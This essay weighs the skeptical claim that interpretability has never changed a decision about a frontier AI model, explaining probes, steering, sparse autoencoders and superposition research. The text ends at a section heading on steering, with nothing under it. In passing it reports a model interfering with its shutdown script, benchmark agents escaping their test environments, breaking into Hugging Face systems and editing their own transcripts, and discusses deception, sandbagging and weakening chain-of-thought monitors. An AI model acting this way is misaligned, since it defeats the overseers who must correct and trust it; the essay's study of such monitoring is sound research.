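# The skeptical case that interpretability has never changed a decision about a frontier AI model

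## What interpretability is, and which decisions it was meant to inform

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains or uses a model's internal workings, rather than only its inputs and outputs. The field exists because developers design a model's training process but don't directly design the mechanisms it produces. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model performs well, and in almost all cases developers do not understand the resulting mechanisms (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*). Advocates have long argued that understanding these mechanisms would help developers decide how to train their models and whether to release them. Skeptics answer that interpretability has never changed a decision about a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models of its time from a leading developer. Whether they are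 right depends on what the methods can show and what counts as changing a decision.

### Activations, features, probes and steering

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. Training sets the model's parameters, the numbers that determine what each layer does. As the model processes a piece of text, each layer computes a list of numbers called an activation. In July 2025, Neel Nanda, who then ran the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that researchers can see every one of these numbers: "We just don't know what any of it means."

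Real activations have thousands of numbers, but this example uses three. Suppose one layer of a model produces the activation (2, −1, 3) when it reads a request, and researchers think the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8) stands for harmful intent. To measure how strongly the activation points in that direction, they take the dot product, multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results: (2 × 0.6) + (−1 × 0) + (3 × 0.8) = 3.6. A second request that produces the activation (1, 4, 0) scores only 0.6. Researchers use the word "feature" for a direction or component, like this one, that appears to stand for a single concept.

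A probe classifies a text by comparing such a score with a cut-off. Researchers collect activations from texts already labeled harmful or harmless, and train a small classifier to find the direction and cut-off that best separate the two groups. With a cut-off of 2, the probe in the example flags the first request and passes the second. Probes take almost no compute to run, but a known weakness is that they detect correlation, so a police report about a crime might score as high as a request for help committing one.

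Steering changes the activation. Adding twice the direction to (2, −1, 3) gives (3.2, −1, 4.6) and raises the score from 3.6 to 5.6. Subtracting 3.6 times the direction gives (−0.16, −1, 0.12) and lowers the score to zero. The model then completes its computation from the altered numbers. If its behavior shifts as expected for the concept, that is evidence that the direction helps cause the behavior. In a well-known demonstration, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the resulting model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

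Researchers find such directions in two ways. In the example, they began with a concept and looked for something in the network that matched it. In the original form of mechanistic interpretability, researchers start with the network instead. They split it into parts, propose a role for each part, and test the proposal. One tool for the splitting is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a few active features out of a very large set. In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reported that the company had found over 30 million features in a medium-sized model, and guessed that even a small model may hold a billion or more concepts. He also described circuits, which are chains of features that carry out a computation. When someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a "Dallas" feature triggers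 a "Texas" feature, which together with "capital" leads to "Austin". Ambitious interpretability is the aim of explaining all or nearly all of a model this way.

### What counts as looking inside

Most of what developers know about their models comes from simpler sources than interpretability. In behavioral testing, they give the model tasks and score what it does. They also read the reasoning, often called the chain of thought, that many current models write before they answer. Both are black-box methods because they need only the model's text and actions. White-box methods, such as probes and steering, need access to its internals. Written reasoning is still output, and it may leave out or misstate what drove an answer.

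Reading a model's reasoning is often good enough to explain its behavior. Nanda described to Wiblin how his team investigated a model that had interfered with a script that would shut it down partway through a set of ten math problems. They started with the simplest method, reading the model's reasoning, and found that it put finishing the problems ahead of allowing the shutdown. To test that explanation, they told the model in the prompt that allowing the shutdown mattered more than the task. The resistance disappeared, and the team ended the project without using any white-box method. Nanda also described a case in which the reasoning left out the cause of the behavior. A model asked whether magnesium or aluminum has the higher atomic number sometimes gave an inconsistent answer when asked again with the names swapped. It gave plausible reasoning for each answer but never mentioned the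 order of the names, which had caused the inconsistency.

A much larger investigation relied on written reasoning in July 2026, after AI agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped their closed test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Henry (2026), a researcher who builds probes, recounts in the blog post *Unread, Not Unreadable* that the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and worked from about 1,300 transcripts. The agents had looked for ways to edit those transcripts, and METR judged that they had succeeded, in small ways, in roughly 7% of the ones it evaluated. Henry found no mention of activations or interpretability in METR's 91 pages of reporting or OpenAI's 51. The episode does not clearly favor white-box methods, however, because OpenAI concluded that its existing monitor of written reasoning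 would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach if it had been running.

Reading the reasoning is therefore the simpler baseline that a white-box method must beat to be worth using. That baseline may be getting weaker. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote for Anthropic's interpretability team that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also worries in its *Technical primer* (2026) that useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops.

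### The decisions a developer makes

A finding about a model's internals could, in principle, bear on any of these choices:

- what data the model learns from, and which behaviors earn a reward during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that strengthens whatever scores well;
- which checkpoint to ship, a checkpoint being a copy of the model that the developer saves at some point in training;
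- whether to release the model, and to whom: the public, selected customers, or only the developer's own staff;
- which safeguards to attach, such as filters on requests and answers, monitors on live traffic, or limits on the tools the model can use;
- when to restrict or withdraw a model that is already in use.

Leading developers have written some of these choices into formal policies. METR compared three such policies in an early version of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It found that they set conditions for halting development and deployment, and that they called for evaluations during training, before deployment and after deployment.

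Recent events at Anthropic show how large these decisions can be. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, of its next model by at least six weeks. It also planned an experimental 14-day wait before using any frontier-advancing model in research on its successors. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models. The pretraining delay was mainly meant to buy time to secure the model's weights (its parameters) and improve its alignment. These reasons are too general for an outsider to tell whether any finding about a model's internals played a part. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, did connect interpretability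 to such decisions in principle, writing that the risk of losing control of a model depends on how carefully developers train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong.

The system card usually gives more detail. Developers publish this document alongside a new model to describe the tests they ran, the results, the safeguards, and often their reasons for going ahead with the release. System cards can be very long. For example, Lindsey's evidence about Claude Mythos 5.2 is in Section 6.6.4.10 of a card that covers two models. They are the best public record of how developers reach their decisions, though developers write the cards and choose what to include.

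### What advocates promised

Sharkey and colleagues, a group of 29 researchers from AI companies, universities and nonprofits, put monitoring and auditing first among their hoped-for uses of interpretability. They argue that a model might deceive its users, deliberately underperform on a test, or tell people what they want to hear, and that studying its inputs and outputs may not reveal all of this. The problem gets worse if training rewards models for appearing to have the properties an evaluation checks. They conclude that evaluators should also look for warning signs in a model's internals.

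The group thought that such white-box evaluations were "likely feasible today", even with shallow methods. It may be hard to separate a feature that recognizes deception in a text from a mechanism that makes the model deceive, but a crude detector that flags both would still catch the dangerous one. The researchers also proposed live monitoring of internals, similar to existing content moderation, and a variant that would raise an alarm when a model acts for unusual reasons, even if nobody can describe those reasons. They thought developers could benefit from attacking their own models before release. Other researchers had found a direction in the activations that governs whether a model refuses harmful requests, and had then searched for inputs that suppress it. A developer that uses access to its model's internals to attack it, and still cannot make it misbehave, has a better argument that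 the model is safe to release.

These proposals apply to most of the decisions in the list. However, the researchers acknowledged that it is difficult to check whether learned features capture every concerning pattern, and that attempts to remove dangerous knowledge by altering activations had not yet matched other methods.

Amodei went further in 2025. He wanted a "brain scan" that would have a high probability of finding a wide range of problems in a model, including tendencies to lie or seek power, and he thought such scans would likely be a key part of how Anthropic tested and deployed its most capable models. He was betting strongly that interpretability would reach this point within five to ten years, while Anthropic's goal was that it could "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. His evidence at the time was modest. In one experiment, a team at Anthropic deliberately planted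 a flaw in a model and several other teams worked out what it was, some of them making productive use of interpretability tools. Amodei conceded that a gap remained between theory and practical value. By December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team had turned from its long-term agenda toward work it expected to affect safety within 18 months.

### Three versions of the skeptical claim

Doubts about interpretability's practical value are also common inside the field. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) write that people often see interpretability work as lacking influence on training practices or deployment decisions. They report that 21.8% of the papers submitted to a 2025 workshop on making the research actionable were flagged by at least one reviewer as not actionable enough. They also cite successes, including one in which roboticists used a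 method that traces a model's behavior back to individual training examples, discarded the harmful ones, and got state-of-the-art results from a third of the original data.

Neither kind of evidence settles much about frontier models. Most white-box methods require direct access to a model's weights, and the strongest models are usually proprietary, so the relevant cases arise mainly inside a few companies. The skeptical claim about those cases has three versions that are easy to confuse.

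- The reverse-engineering claim: no finding from full reverse-engineering has changed a decision about a frontier model.
- The white-box claim: no white-box method of any kind, however simple, has changed one.
- The release claim: white-box findings have changed some decisions, but never whether a developer released a model.

The white-box claim is the boldest, and a single counterexample would refute it. If a developer added a safeguard because of the results of a probe, the white-box claim would be false, but the reverse-engineering and release claims would stand. Sparse autoencoders are a harder case. They belong to the reverse-engineering program, but a researcher who uses one to find a single informative feature has not explained any mechanism. A decision based on that feature would therefore be only weak evidence against the reverse-engineering claim.

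All three versions need a rule for when a finding has changed a decision. Here, a finding has changed a decision, and is therefore decision-relevant, if the developer would have acted differently without it. This rule follows Orgad and colleagues, who count as actions only decisions "that would not have been taken otherwise." Suppose that behavioral tests show a checkpoint lying about its work, a deception probe also fires, and the developer retrains the model. The probe's result is not decision-relevant, because the developer would have retrained anyway. It would be decision-relevant if the behavioral tests had found nothing and the probe's alarm had prompted the search that led to retraining, even if nobody ever learned how the deception worked.

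*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that translates activations into readable text, and reports that the tool helped diagnose safety-relevant behaviors in Claude Opus 4.6 before release. This use in an audit counts as decision-relevant only if the diagnosis led Anthropic to train, release, restrict or monitor the model differently.

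If a scan finds nothing wrong and the developer ships the model as planned, the scan passes the test only if the developer would have held the model back without it. The test leaves out any confidence the scan added, because the skeptics' claim is about decisions. Outsiders rarely know what a company would otherwise have done, so the best available evidence is a developer's own statement that it changed course because of a finding. Without such a statement, a system card may show that the finding came before the change and that no behavioral test had already supported the same change.

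## The argument that large models are too complex to reverse-engineer

One explanation for the skeptical claim is that large models are too complex to reverse-engineer, so interpretability has never produced a finding that a decision could depend on. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argued for this view in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, a month after Amodei published his essay. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works to reduce risks from AI, so he shares the field's goal. He and his co-author expect mechanistic interpretability to fail because of this complexity, and they think its record supports that view. They recommend putting fewer resources into it and planning on the assumption that it will not work.

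### Complexity and compression

Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that large AI models are complex systems, which have a huge number of parts with countless weak connections between them, and properties that a smaller number of the same parts would not show. Developers have found that greater complexity makes models more powerful. Scientists usually study complex systems at a higher level. Meteorologists do not follow every molecule in the atmosphere, and few psychologists explain a person's behavior by adding up each neuron's contribution. Hendrycks and Hiscott also doubt that a model's reasoning breaks down into steps a person could follow. People often cannot explain their own choices, such as why they took one parking space and not the one beside it.

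Christopher Potts, who studies language and AI at Stanford, replied to this kind of skepticism a few months later. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) points out that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists have not given up on. He is right about access, since a researcher can record every activation in a model, change one number and run the model again, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. That access does not make an explanation any shorter, though. Biology also counts against a strict reading of the premise, since biologists have learned a great deal from studying genes and cells as well as whole animals.

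The compression argument holds that a large model probably can't be reduced to an explanation short enough for a person to keep in mind. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while such an explanation might be a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. That is about a billionth of the size of even a one-terabyte model. Hendrycks and Hiscott reason that if an explanation that short could capture what a model does, developers could probably build a far smaller model that does the same thing. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could decide whether an image contains a pedestrian, someone would have solved the problem long ago.

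A short account also leaves out exceptions. Much of a model's complexity handles unusual cases that no simple rule covers, and these are often the dangerous ones. An explanation of the usual pattern could therefore make a developer more confident about a model without revealing how it handles the unusual cases.

### How much a single answer requires

The compression argument works well against ambitious interpretability, at least if the full account has to fit in a person's head. But a developer who has one question about a model may not need a full account. Nanda's team, for example, asked whether the order of two names had affected a model's answer about atomic numbers, which is a yes-or-no question however large the model is. A probe is longer than a yes-or-no answer but still small. If a model's activations have 5,000 numbers, the probe's direction and cut-off take up about 10 kilobytes.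 The probe doesn't explain the model's computation, but a developer who only wants to flag harmful requests can do without that explanation.

Explaining the mechanism behind a single response takes a lot of work. Anthropic's *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* (2025) estimated that a person needed a few hours to understand the circuits its method revealed, even for prompts of only tens of words. At three hours for every 50 words, a 5,000-word chain of thought would take 300 hours, or more if the effort grows faster than length. The obstacle here is labor, which AI agents can supply. Agents could also search an explanation far too long for a person to read. One commenter on a 2023 post against interpretability worried that people might need an AI to interpret the interpretation, and then another to interpret that one.

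The point about exceptions has more force when a question covers every possible input than when it covers one case, such as whether the model planned to deceive the user in a particular conversation. A release decision raises the broader question of whether the model will ever deceive a user in a way that matters, and no explanation of a single response can settle that. Behavioral tests have the same weakness because testers can only try a sample of inputs. The exceptions that explanations miss are a reason to prefer behavioral tests only if those tests reach rare cases more often than white-box methods do.

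### The record of failed methods

Hendrycks and Hiscott write that, after more than a decade of effort, the returns from interpretability have been "roughly nonexistent". As evidence, they cite a series of methods that raised hopes and then disappointed.

Feature visualization, which dates from 2015, tries to show in pictures what makes a given neuron in an image classifier respond. Some neurons did seem to respond to recognizable things such as whiskers. But many respond to several unrelated things, and the pictures are often too strange to interpret unless someone hand-picks them. The version of the essay on the website of the magazine AI Frontiers includes a figure from a study that found ordinary photographs explained a classifier's responses better than the best of these artificial pictures.

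Saliency maps highlight the parts of an input that supposedly mattered most to a model's decision. To test them, researchers replaced the numbers in a trained model's layers with random ones, which destroys what the model has learned, then redrew the maps. The essay's example is guided backpropagation, one of several techniques for making these maps, and its maps barely changed. A map that looks the same for a trained model and a scrambled one cannot show what the model learned in training.

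A 2021 study found a similar problem in BERT, an early language model from Google. The sentences that most strongly activated a single neuron showed a convincing pattern, but when the researchers searched a different dataset, the same neuron responded most strongly to sentences of another kind.

These three results are good reasons to distrust a convincing picture, but they are weaker evidence that large models are impossible to understand. In the saliency and BERT studies, researchers caught the error with an ordinary control (a scrambled model, a second dataset), and later work can use the same controls.

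*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) comes closer to testing the complexity argument because it studies Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters, which was large for its time. The paper examines how the model, given a multiple-choice question, gets from the correct answer to its letter. The researchers used tools such as activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another to see whether the output changes. They identified a small set of components that produce the answer letter, and found that some of them represent, at least in part, something like "the Nth item in a list". When they replaced the usual answer labels with random ones, this explanation proved only partial.

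Hendrycks and Hiscott describe the Chinchilla project as an intensive, months-long effort and doubt that anyone could understand large models this way. The researchers concluded that existing techniques scale naturally to a model of Chinchilla's size. They can both be right, because the tools worked on a large model but produced an explanation that covered one narrow task and held only in part when the format changed. The critics warn that such explanations leave out exceptions, and this one did so on a task far simpler than anything a release decision would depend on. The critics' most recent example is the sparse autoencoder, which did worse than a simple baseline when DeepMind used it to detect harmful intent.

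Potts disputes the idea that interpretability research has produced nothing useful. In 2013, for instance, two researchers used a new method for examining a network's decisions to find a state-of-the-art image classifier. He also counts informal analysis of how networks behave as interpretability, which makes the record look better than it would under a stricter definition. On safety, though, he largely agrees with the skeptics. His example is OpenAI's GPT-4o, which became extremely eager to flatter and agree with its users. By his account, people detected the problem from the model's behavior, traced its causes without formal interpretability methods, and fixed the model, which was already in use, by changing the later stages of its training and its standing instructions. As far as the public knows, no analysis of the model's mechanisms gave a warning or shaped the fix. "I still don't have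 a success story to point to here," Potts wrote.

### What earlier critics added

Earlier critics asked more directly what a safety decision would gain from interpretability. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Segerie (2023) disagreed with most of the 20 ways Nanda thought the research might reduce risk. One of his main targets was "enumerative safety", the hope that researchers could list all of a model's features and check for dangerous ones. He argued that single features are not dangerous in themselves. A feature that responds to pictures of guns might only mean that the model can recognize a gun. The abilities that worry developers, such as hacking, come from many features working together. If he is right, developers could not use a complete list of features to decide whether to release a model, so his objection would stand even if reverse-engineering succeeded.

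Segerie also thought that simpler methods would usually make discoveries before interpretability did. If DeepMind announced that it had discovered deception in a model, he expected that ordinary prompting would have played a large part. He noted that interpretability tended to explain phenomena after researchers had discovered them in other ways. For example, researchers measured performance during training and found that models can suddenly acquire the ability to copy a repeated sequence. Interpretability research then linked this change to components called induction heads. Under the counterfactual test for decision-relevance, an explanation found after the discovery counts only if it changes what the developer does next.

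Segerie borrowed a rule from Stephen Casper, who had written a series of posts on interpretability from an engineer's point of view: "it's important not to grade different classes of solutions each on different curves." Researchers had recently found strings of text that broke the safeguards of leading chatbots, without interpreting the models' internals. Segerie suspected that the same result would have caused far more excitement if it had come from mechanistic interpretability. Casper's rule turns a general doubt about complexity into an experimental test of whether the white-box method beats the best alternative at the same task.

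Replies to Segerie's post framed the compression argument in terms of loss, a measure of how wrong a model's predictions are. One way to test an explanation is to replace part of the model with it and see how much the loss rises. One commenter observed that explanations usually perform worse than much smaller models, even when researchers choose the easiest parts to explain. Work on curve detectors, neurons in an image model that respond to curved lines, explained about half of the loss. The commenter guessed that this was well under a tenth of the information, because the last improvements in loss are the hardest to achieve.

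Another argument from this period borrows the idea of computational irreducibility, which ecologists apply to systems whose future nobody can predict by a shortcut. An astronomer can calculate the Earth's position millions of years from now without simulating the steps in between, but nobody can do the same for an ecosystem. If an advanced AI system and its surroundings are like an ecosystem, the only reliable way to learn what the system will do is to run it in those surroundings. Even a complete account of the network would not be enough, because it leaves out the world in which the network acts. But predictability comes in degrees, and simplified models work much better in chemistry than in ecology. The argument also has little force against live monitoring, because a monitor that checks a running model's activations for signs of deception does not have to predict the model's future.

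Segerie preferred to monitor written reasoning because he expected the first AI systems capable of devising a catastrophic plan would have to write some of it down. One of the researchers he had quoted replied that a model need not spell out its deception in any readable form. Evidence since then has favored that reply. Lindsey notes that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's. In a later review of his post, Segerie conceded that some of its claims were now incorrect and became more hopeful about interpretability, mainly because of sparse autoencoders and representation engineering. He still thought the post was right about which work should come first.

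### Whether single neurons are legible after all

Pessimism about reverse-engineering also rested on the observation that many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated concepts, a property called polysemanticity. Each layer of a language model contains a block of neurons (the MLP). Each neuron computes one number from its input, multiplies a fixed list of numbers by it, and adds the result to the residual stream, the running activation that passes from layer to layer.

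The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated concepts, was superposition. On this theory, a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that neurons can be polysemantic for other reasons too. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes how Anthropic tested superposition on a very small model that had to represent 400 features with only 30 neurons. When features were common, the model gave each feature it represented its own neuron and left out the rest. When they were rarer, features shared neurons, in some cases three features to every two neurons.

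For example, two neurons can represent three concepts using the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only the first concept is present, the activation is (1, 0). Its dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so a cut-off at zero correctly picks out the first concept. If all three are present, the directions sum to (0, 0) and the information is lost. The scheme therefore works only for concepts that rarely appear together. It also makes single neurons hard to interpret, because all three concepts change the value of the first neuron. Researchers who accepted this theory trained sparse autoencoders to separate the concepts.

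In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, who had helped build the case for superposition, said that he had misread the evidence. In 2019, he and a colleague had found that a car feature in an image model seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata writes that no later part of the network reads that combination back out, and that he knows of no second published example. He also retrained the model with modern changes to its architecture. In the last layer, 99–100% of the new version's neurons were interpretable, compared with almost none in the original.

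His figures for language models changed just as sharply. In 2023 a project that he started at OpenAI judged about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. From preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata now estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job. Another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He thinks that most apparent mixtures come from a neuron's role growing in small steps. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually the phrase "do it yourself". He warns that the percentages depend on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one job.

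Three other studies from 2026 reached similar results by different methods:

- Earlier in the year, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had found that explanations in terms of neurons are as sparse as explanations in terms of sparse autoencoder features.
- Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to Cammarata's essay that he co-wrote, studied an open mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token (a word or part of a word) to a few of its many sub-networks. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in those sub-networks raised the loss by only 2.9%. AI agents wrote short descriptions of neurons, and a second model used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would fire on a passage, with 95% accuracy when the comparison was random text.
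- Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, worked in Anthropic's fellowship program and looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron helped to produce the word "John" in two unrelated answers, one naming a password cracker (John the Ripper) and the other naming a Gospel writer, while an automated description of when it fires did not mention John at all. They found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

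These findings weaken the claim that the parts of a large model have no meaning people could grasp, but they do much less to show that people could grasp the whole. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep per token to hold the rise in loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. With a ten-word description of each neuron, explaining how the largest model processes a single token would take nearly three million words. The number needed clearly grows with model size, but how quickly is uncertain, since it rose much less in other families, only 1.4-fold in Granite.

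A small rise in loss also may not mean that little is missing. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, the interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq argues that common predictions need only a small part of a capable model. He suggests that if someone destroyed 95% of the circuits in GPT-4, the remaining 5% might still get most of these predictions roughly right. By the same reasoning, the 92.2% of activations that Goodfire's researchers switched off could include much of what the model uses in rare situations. Because of this worry about exceptions, the pseudonymous testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks for tests on jailbreaks (prompts written to defeat a model's safeguards), gibberish, and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. testingthewaters also points out that outsiders cannot tell whether the results carry over to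 companies' closed models, whose architectures are not public.

Superposition may still occur outside the MLP neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like it in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater. Probes and steering vectors often operate on residual stream activations, and interpretable neurons would not make those activations interpretable.

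The results most relevant to developers' decisions are in Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), which covers uses of neurons in safety work on open models. Neurons chosen for their apparent meaning generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods did, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviors in models that had received further training. Neurons have the advantage of needing no labeled examples or extra training, but this is a modest gain for a developer who already has a good classifier.

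### The alternative that Hendrycks favors

Hendrycks and Hiscott still want researchers to look inside models. They favor representation engineering, which looks for meaning in patterns of activity across many neurons and then strengthens or suppresses those patterns. One of their reasons is that models often behave much the same after someone removes whole layers, which suggests that individual parts matter less than how they are organized. They report that the approach has made models more honest and more resistant to attack, and has made them unlearn knowledge with dangerous uses. Representation engineering requires access to a model's activations, so it is white-box work, like probes and steering. Their essay therefore supports the reverse-engineering claim but not the white-box claim. They also name no decision about a frontier model that representation engineering has changed.

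Representation engineering also has compression problems. A single direction that stands for honesty is a much shorter summary than any circuit diagram, and it may fail in the unusual cases that Hendrycks and Hiscott worry about. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) tests the common assumption that adding more of a direction gives more of the same concept. Hewitt trained one steering vector that made a model perform four different tasks, depending on how strongly he applied it. He also trained two vectors that each steered toward a different task, and whose sum steered toward an unrelated third task. Because he trained the vectors to do this, the experiment shows that a model can respond this way but not how often it does. Hewitt sees no reason to think that vectors from other methods are more natural. He advises researchers to expect that a model may respond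 to any intervention in a complicated way, and to judge each one by strong evaluations of its effects.

Shone and Dunlap examined public models that had been through unlearning methods meant to remove hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, and found that most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A developer who relied on such a method when deciding to release a model could release the knowledge with it.

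## Whether sparse autoencoders beat simpler methods

By 2024 the sparse autoencoder (SAE) had become one of the most popular tools in mechanistic interpretability. Researchers hoped it would separate the concepts that superposition had packed together and make any activation readable. In 2025 three studies compared SAEs with simpler methods on practical tasks, as Casper's rule about grading on a single curve requires, and the simpler methods nearly always did better.

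### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers train an SAE on activations from the model they want to study. The SAE's first half, the encoder, converts an activation into a much longer list of numbers, one per feature, and sets nearly all of them to zero. Its second half, the decoder, converts that list back into an approximate copy of the activation. For an activation x, the two steps are:

z = f(Ax + b)

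x̂ = Dz + c

The list z holds the strength of each feature. Training sets A, b, D and c. The function f replaces weak values with zero. Each column of D is the direction for one feature, so the copy x̂ is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by its strength, plus the constant c.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, give a common form of the loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible:

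loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₀

The first term is the reconstruction error, which adds up the squared differences between the activation and its copy. The second is the sparsity penalty, which multiplies the number of active features by λ, which the researchers choose. Other versions penalize the total strength of the features, or keep only the strongest few. The penalty is based on the assumption that text on the internet covers a vast number of concepts, but a single sentence usually involves only a few (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025, *Position*). In a typical case, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with 73,728 features on activations of 2,304 numbers, with 80 to 320 features active at a time.

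Suppose a toy SAE takes activations of two numbers and has three features, with the directions (1, 0) for dogs, (−0.6, 0.8) for French and (−0.6, −0.8) for legal text. If the activation is (−1, 2), the encoder takes its dot product with each direction and gets −1 for dogs, 2.2 for French and −1 for legal text. It sets the negative values to zero, so only French stays active. The decoder multiplies the French direction by 2.2 and produces the copy (−1.32, 1.76). The two numbers are off by 0.32 and 0.24, so the reconstruction error is 0.32² + 0.24² = 0.16. With one active feature and λ = 0.2, the loss is 0.16 + 0.2 = 0.36.

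A different encoder could report French at 2.5 and dogs at 0.5, which would reproduce the activation exactly. But the second active feature raises the penalty to 0.4, so training favors the French-only answer. If the researchers lower λ to 0.1, the loss is 0.26 for French alone and 0.20 for French with dogs, so training favors the two-feature answer. Whether the text counts as partly about dogs therefore depends on the researchers' choice of λ.

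Features in real SAEs start out without names. There are too many to label by hand, so researchers show a language model some texts that strongly activate a feature and some that don't, and ask what the first group has in common. The answer becomes the feature's label. They score the label by how well a language model can use it to predict the feature's activity on new texts. Labels can still be badly wrong. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found a feature that picked out Italian places almost perfectly but was labeled "names of researchers and scientific authors."

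### Detecting harmful intent

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had invested heavily in SAEs, and reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with ambitious goals, they should already make possible something that was hard without them. *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, published by Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues in March 2025, reports a test of this idea. The task was to detect users with harmful intent from the activations of Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model with about nine billion parameters.

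The researchers collected 4,046 training prompts. They disguised some harmful requests with jailbreaks, such as role-play scenarios, and put some alarming texts in harmless prompts that asked only for a word count. For the harder test they used 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks that did not appear in training. They expected SAEs to have an advantage on this test, because a probe limited to a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training set than an ordinary linear probe, which uses every number in the activation.

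The team scored each probe by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. The linear probe scored 1.0 on both the training prompts and new prompts of the same kind, and 0.999 on the shifted ones. A probe using a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training set. With about 20 features, the SAE probe fitted the training data and did well on similar prompts, but it was distinctly worse on the shifted ones, where the team had expected it to do best. Further training of the SAE on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap.

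Part of the explanation is that the SAE's copy of the activations leaves out information. When the researchers trained linear probes on the copies instead of the original activations, AUROC fell by less than 0.003 on familiar prompts but by 0.048 on shifted ones, or 0.039 with the chat-trained SAE. The copies lost little information by the usual measure, but the probes needed it when conditions changed.

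### More than a hundred other tasks

Harmful intent may be an unusually awkward concept for an SAE, so one loss could be unrepresentative. Kantamneni and colleagues, including Nanda, tried 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a named athlete plays basketball. They worked mainly on Gemma 2 9B and repeated the core results on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta.

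The researchers tested whether SAE probes would help someone who wants the best classifier for a task. For each of 113 tasks, they trained five ordinary kinds of probe, kept whichever did best on a set of practice examples, and measured it on unseen ones. They then repeated the procedure with SAE probes added to the options. With plentiful, balanced data, an SAE probe did best on the practice examples for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance on the unseen examples fell slightly. SAE probes also did not help when the researchers cut the number of training examples, made one answer rare, or corrupted some of the labels.

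They also did poorly on shifted data, and here the researchers could see why. One task was to detect the phrase "living room". A single SAE feature, labeled as detecting mentions of living rooms, scored 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 on the same sentences translated into French, because it was not active on the French phrase at all. The label was correct for the data it had been checked on, but a developer who relied on it would have missed the French mentions.

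A team at Anthropic had earlier found that SAE probes did slightly better on one dataset about the misuse of biology. That team combined information from every token of a prompt, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues used only the last one. When Kantamneni and colleagues also combined tokens, the share of datasets on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. The share fell to 8.7% when they gave the ordinary probes a better way of combining tokens, so much of the apparent advantage had come from a weak baseline.

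### Steering toward a concept

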